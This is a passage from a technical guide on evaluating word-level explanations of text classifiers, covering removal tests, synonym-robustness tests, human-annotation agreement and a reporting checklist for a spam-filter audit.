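**A removal test is itself an explanation method.** Deleting one word and recording the fall in probability is how word omission calculates its weights. A removal test therefore measures how closely one explanation method agrees with another. Ju and colleagues compared three methods on film-review sentences, using a BERT classifier. Marg replaces a word with alternatives that BERT considers likely, and HEDGE scores phrases by blanking out the rest of the sentence. Higher scores are better in all three tests:

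| Test | Word omission | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace the top words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Blank out the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method beats the other methods on the test that most resembles it, and scoring the same three kinds of change in another way produced the same winners. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to compare explanation methods.

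That goes too far, because Marg's lead in the replacement test is only 0.013, and without a random baseline the results don't show whether the tests can tell good explanations from worthless ones. HEDGE's win also comes from a different question, whether the important words are enough for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues would say that the explanation's purpose should determine which question to ask. Their answer works less well for deletion and replacement, which both test whether the decision depends on the words. They leave open whether a choice like that changes what a test measures or only how accurate it is. The audit avoids the worst of the problem because it tests whether LIME's lists beat random words, not whether LIME beats a rival. But LIME deletes words, as the audit's test does, so the team should repeat the test with replacement.

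An explanation may change because the classifier reached the same decision from different words. Ju and colleagues raise this objection to a test in which researchers replace a few words with synonyms, check that the classifier's decision stays the same, and call an explainer unreliable if its list of important words changes. Ju and colleagues tested the objection on a system that selects about 20% of the words in a film-review sentence and classifies the sentence from those words alone, so the words it used are known. They searched for synonym replacements that changed the selected words as much as possible without changing the class. The old and new selections had no word in common in 32% of sentences when up to 10% of the words were replaced, and in 51% when up to 20% were replaced.

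For comparison, two random selections of four words from a 19-word sentence share no words 35% of the time. The search looked for the worst cases, so ordinary rewording should cause less change. Still, the result shows that the same label doesn't guarantee the same reasons. Ju and colleagues suggest testing explainers on classifiers trained to resist such replacements and leaving out low-confidence decisions. Any difference between two LIME runs on the same text with different seeds must come from LIME, because neither the text nor the classifier has changed.

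### When agreement with people is informative

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes much the same objection to human agreement as the first trap: what people know about a subject is independent of the model. But Ju and colleagues concede that methods based on deletion or gradients have no access to the words people marked, so if the lists these methods produce match those words much better than chance, the information probably came through the classifier. This argument doesn't apply to an explainer trained on human marks, or to a language model that has learned from human writing which reasons sound right. That is why LEG, the safety filter trained on word labels, needed a removal test as well as overlap scores.

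Agreement with human annotations is even more informative if separate tests show that the classifier uses sensible evidence. Suppose they show that in 95% of reviews a classifier relies on the words people would mark, but an explainer lists those words in only 60%. The classifier's use of odd evidence can explain at most 5 points of the 40-point shortfall, so the explainer must be wrong in at least 35% of reviews.

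*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) built its reference set from words that must agree grammatically, such as a verb and its subject. In "the keys to the cabinet are", a model that reliably predicts "are" despite the nearby singular "cabinet" has probably used "keys", so an explanation should list that word. The study used large models because results from smaller ones did not carry over reliably.

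Human marks can also test the classifier without an explainer. The evaluator gives the classifier only the words people marked and checks whether its decision stays the same. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes how comparisons with human reasons can expose crude patterns, such as when a classifier meant to detect arguments has mostly learned the vocabulary of particular topics. It also cautions that a change in confidence reflects the influence of the unmarked words, so a poor result doesn't prove that people marked the wrong words.

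Human agreement is also useful for evaluating explanations meant to help people rather than to audit a model. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a precondition for understanding an explanation, and understanding as a precondition for finding it useful. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the value of 5!. The model may have memorised 120, but the student needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.

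A tool that highlights words to help moderators read faster could label them "words often found in spam", which is true whether or not the filter used them. Labelling them "why this email was marked as spam" makes a claim about the filter, which needs a removal test to support it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly distinguishes producing plausible reasons from explaining a decision. It cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly altered.

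### What to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* ends with a ten-item reporting checklist, published in July 2026 as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The checklist covers the model, the explainer and the tests, but omits the human side of an evaluation. The table adapts it to the spam filter audit, with invented entries, and adds the omitted human items.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
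| Classifier and output | Filter version 3, training data from 2019 to 2025, probability of spam |
| Sample | 200 emails drawn at random from those labelled spam in May |
| Terms | Single words, repeated words treated as one, six per list, signs kept |
| Explainer settings | LIME, 5,000 altered texts, kernel width 25, words deleted |
| Fit | Median R-squared of 0.81 on 1,000 new altered texts per email |
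| Seeds and stability | Ten seeds, average Jaccard overlap of 0.78 |
| Sanity check | Lists changed almost completely for a copy trained on shuffled labels |
| Removal test | Comprehensiveness with deletion, repeated with replacement |
| Random baseline | Average of ten draws, with the same number of words removed |
| Known weaknesses | Redundant words, negation, unnatural altered texts |
| Source of word labels | None used; reviewers judged each term in its email |
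| Reviewer rules | Full codebook, including how to grade unclear terms |
| Agreement | Two reviewers working independently, kappa of 0.74 before discussion |
| Pass marks | 0.10 above the baseline and four good terms, fixed in advance |

The checklist also covers the explainer's mathematical guarantees. LIME's weights, for example, need not add up to the classifier's probability, so readers shouldn't treat them as shares of it. If the evaluation uses a labelled vocabulary or human rationales, the report should state who chose the words, whether they had seen any explanations, and whether a language model made the first suggestions.

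Readers need the four counts, not just percentages, to recalculate the 20% and its interval. They also need the removal score and grades for each email to apply their own pass marks.
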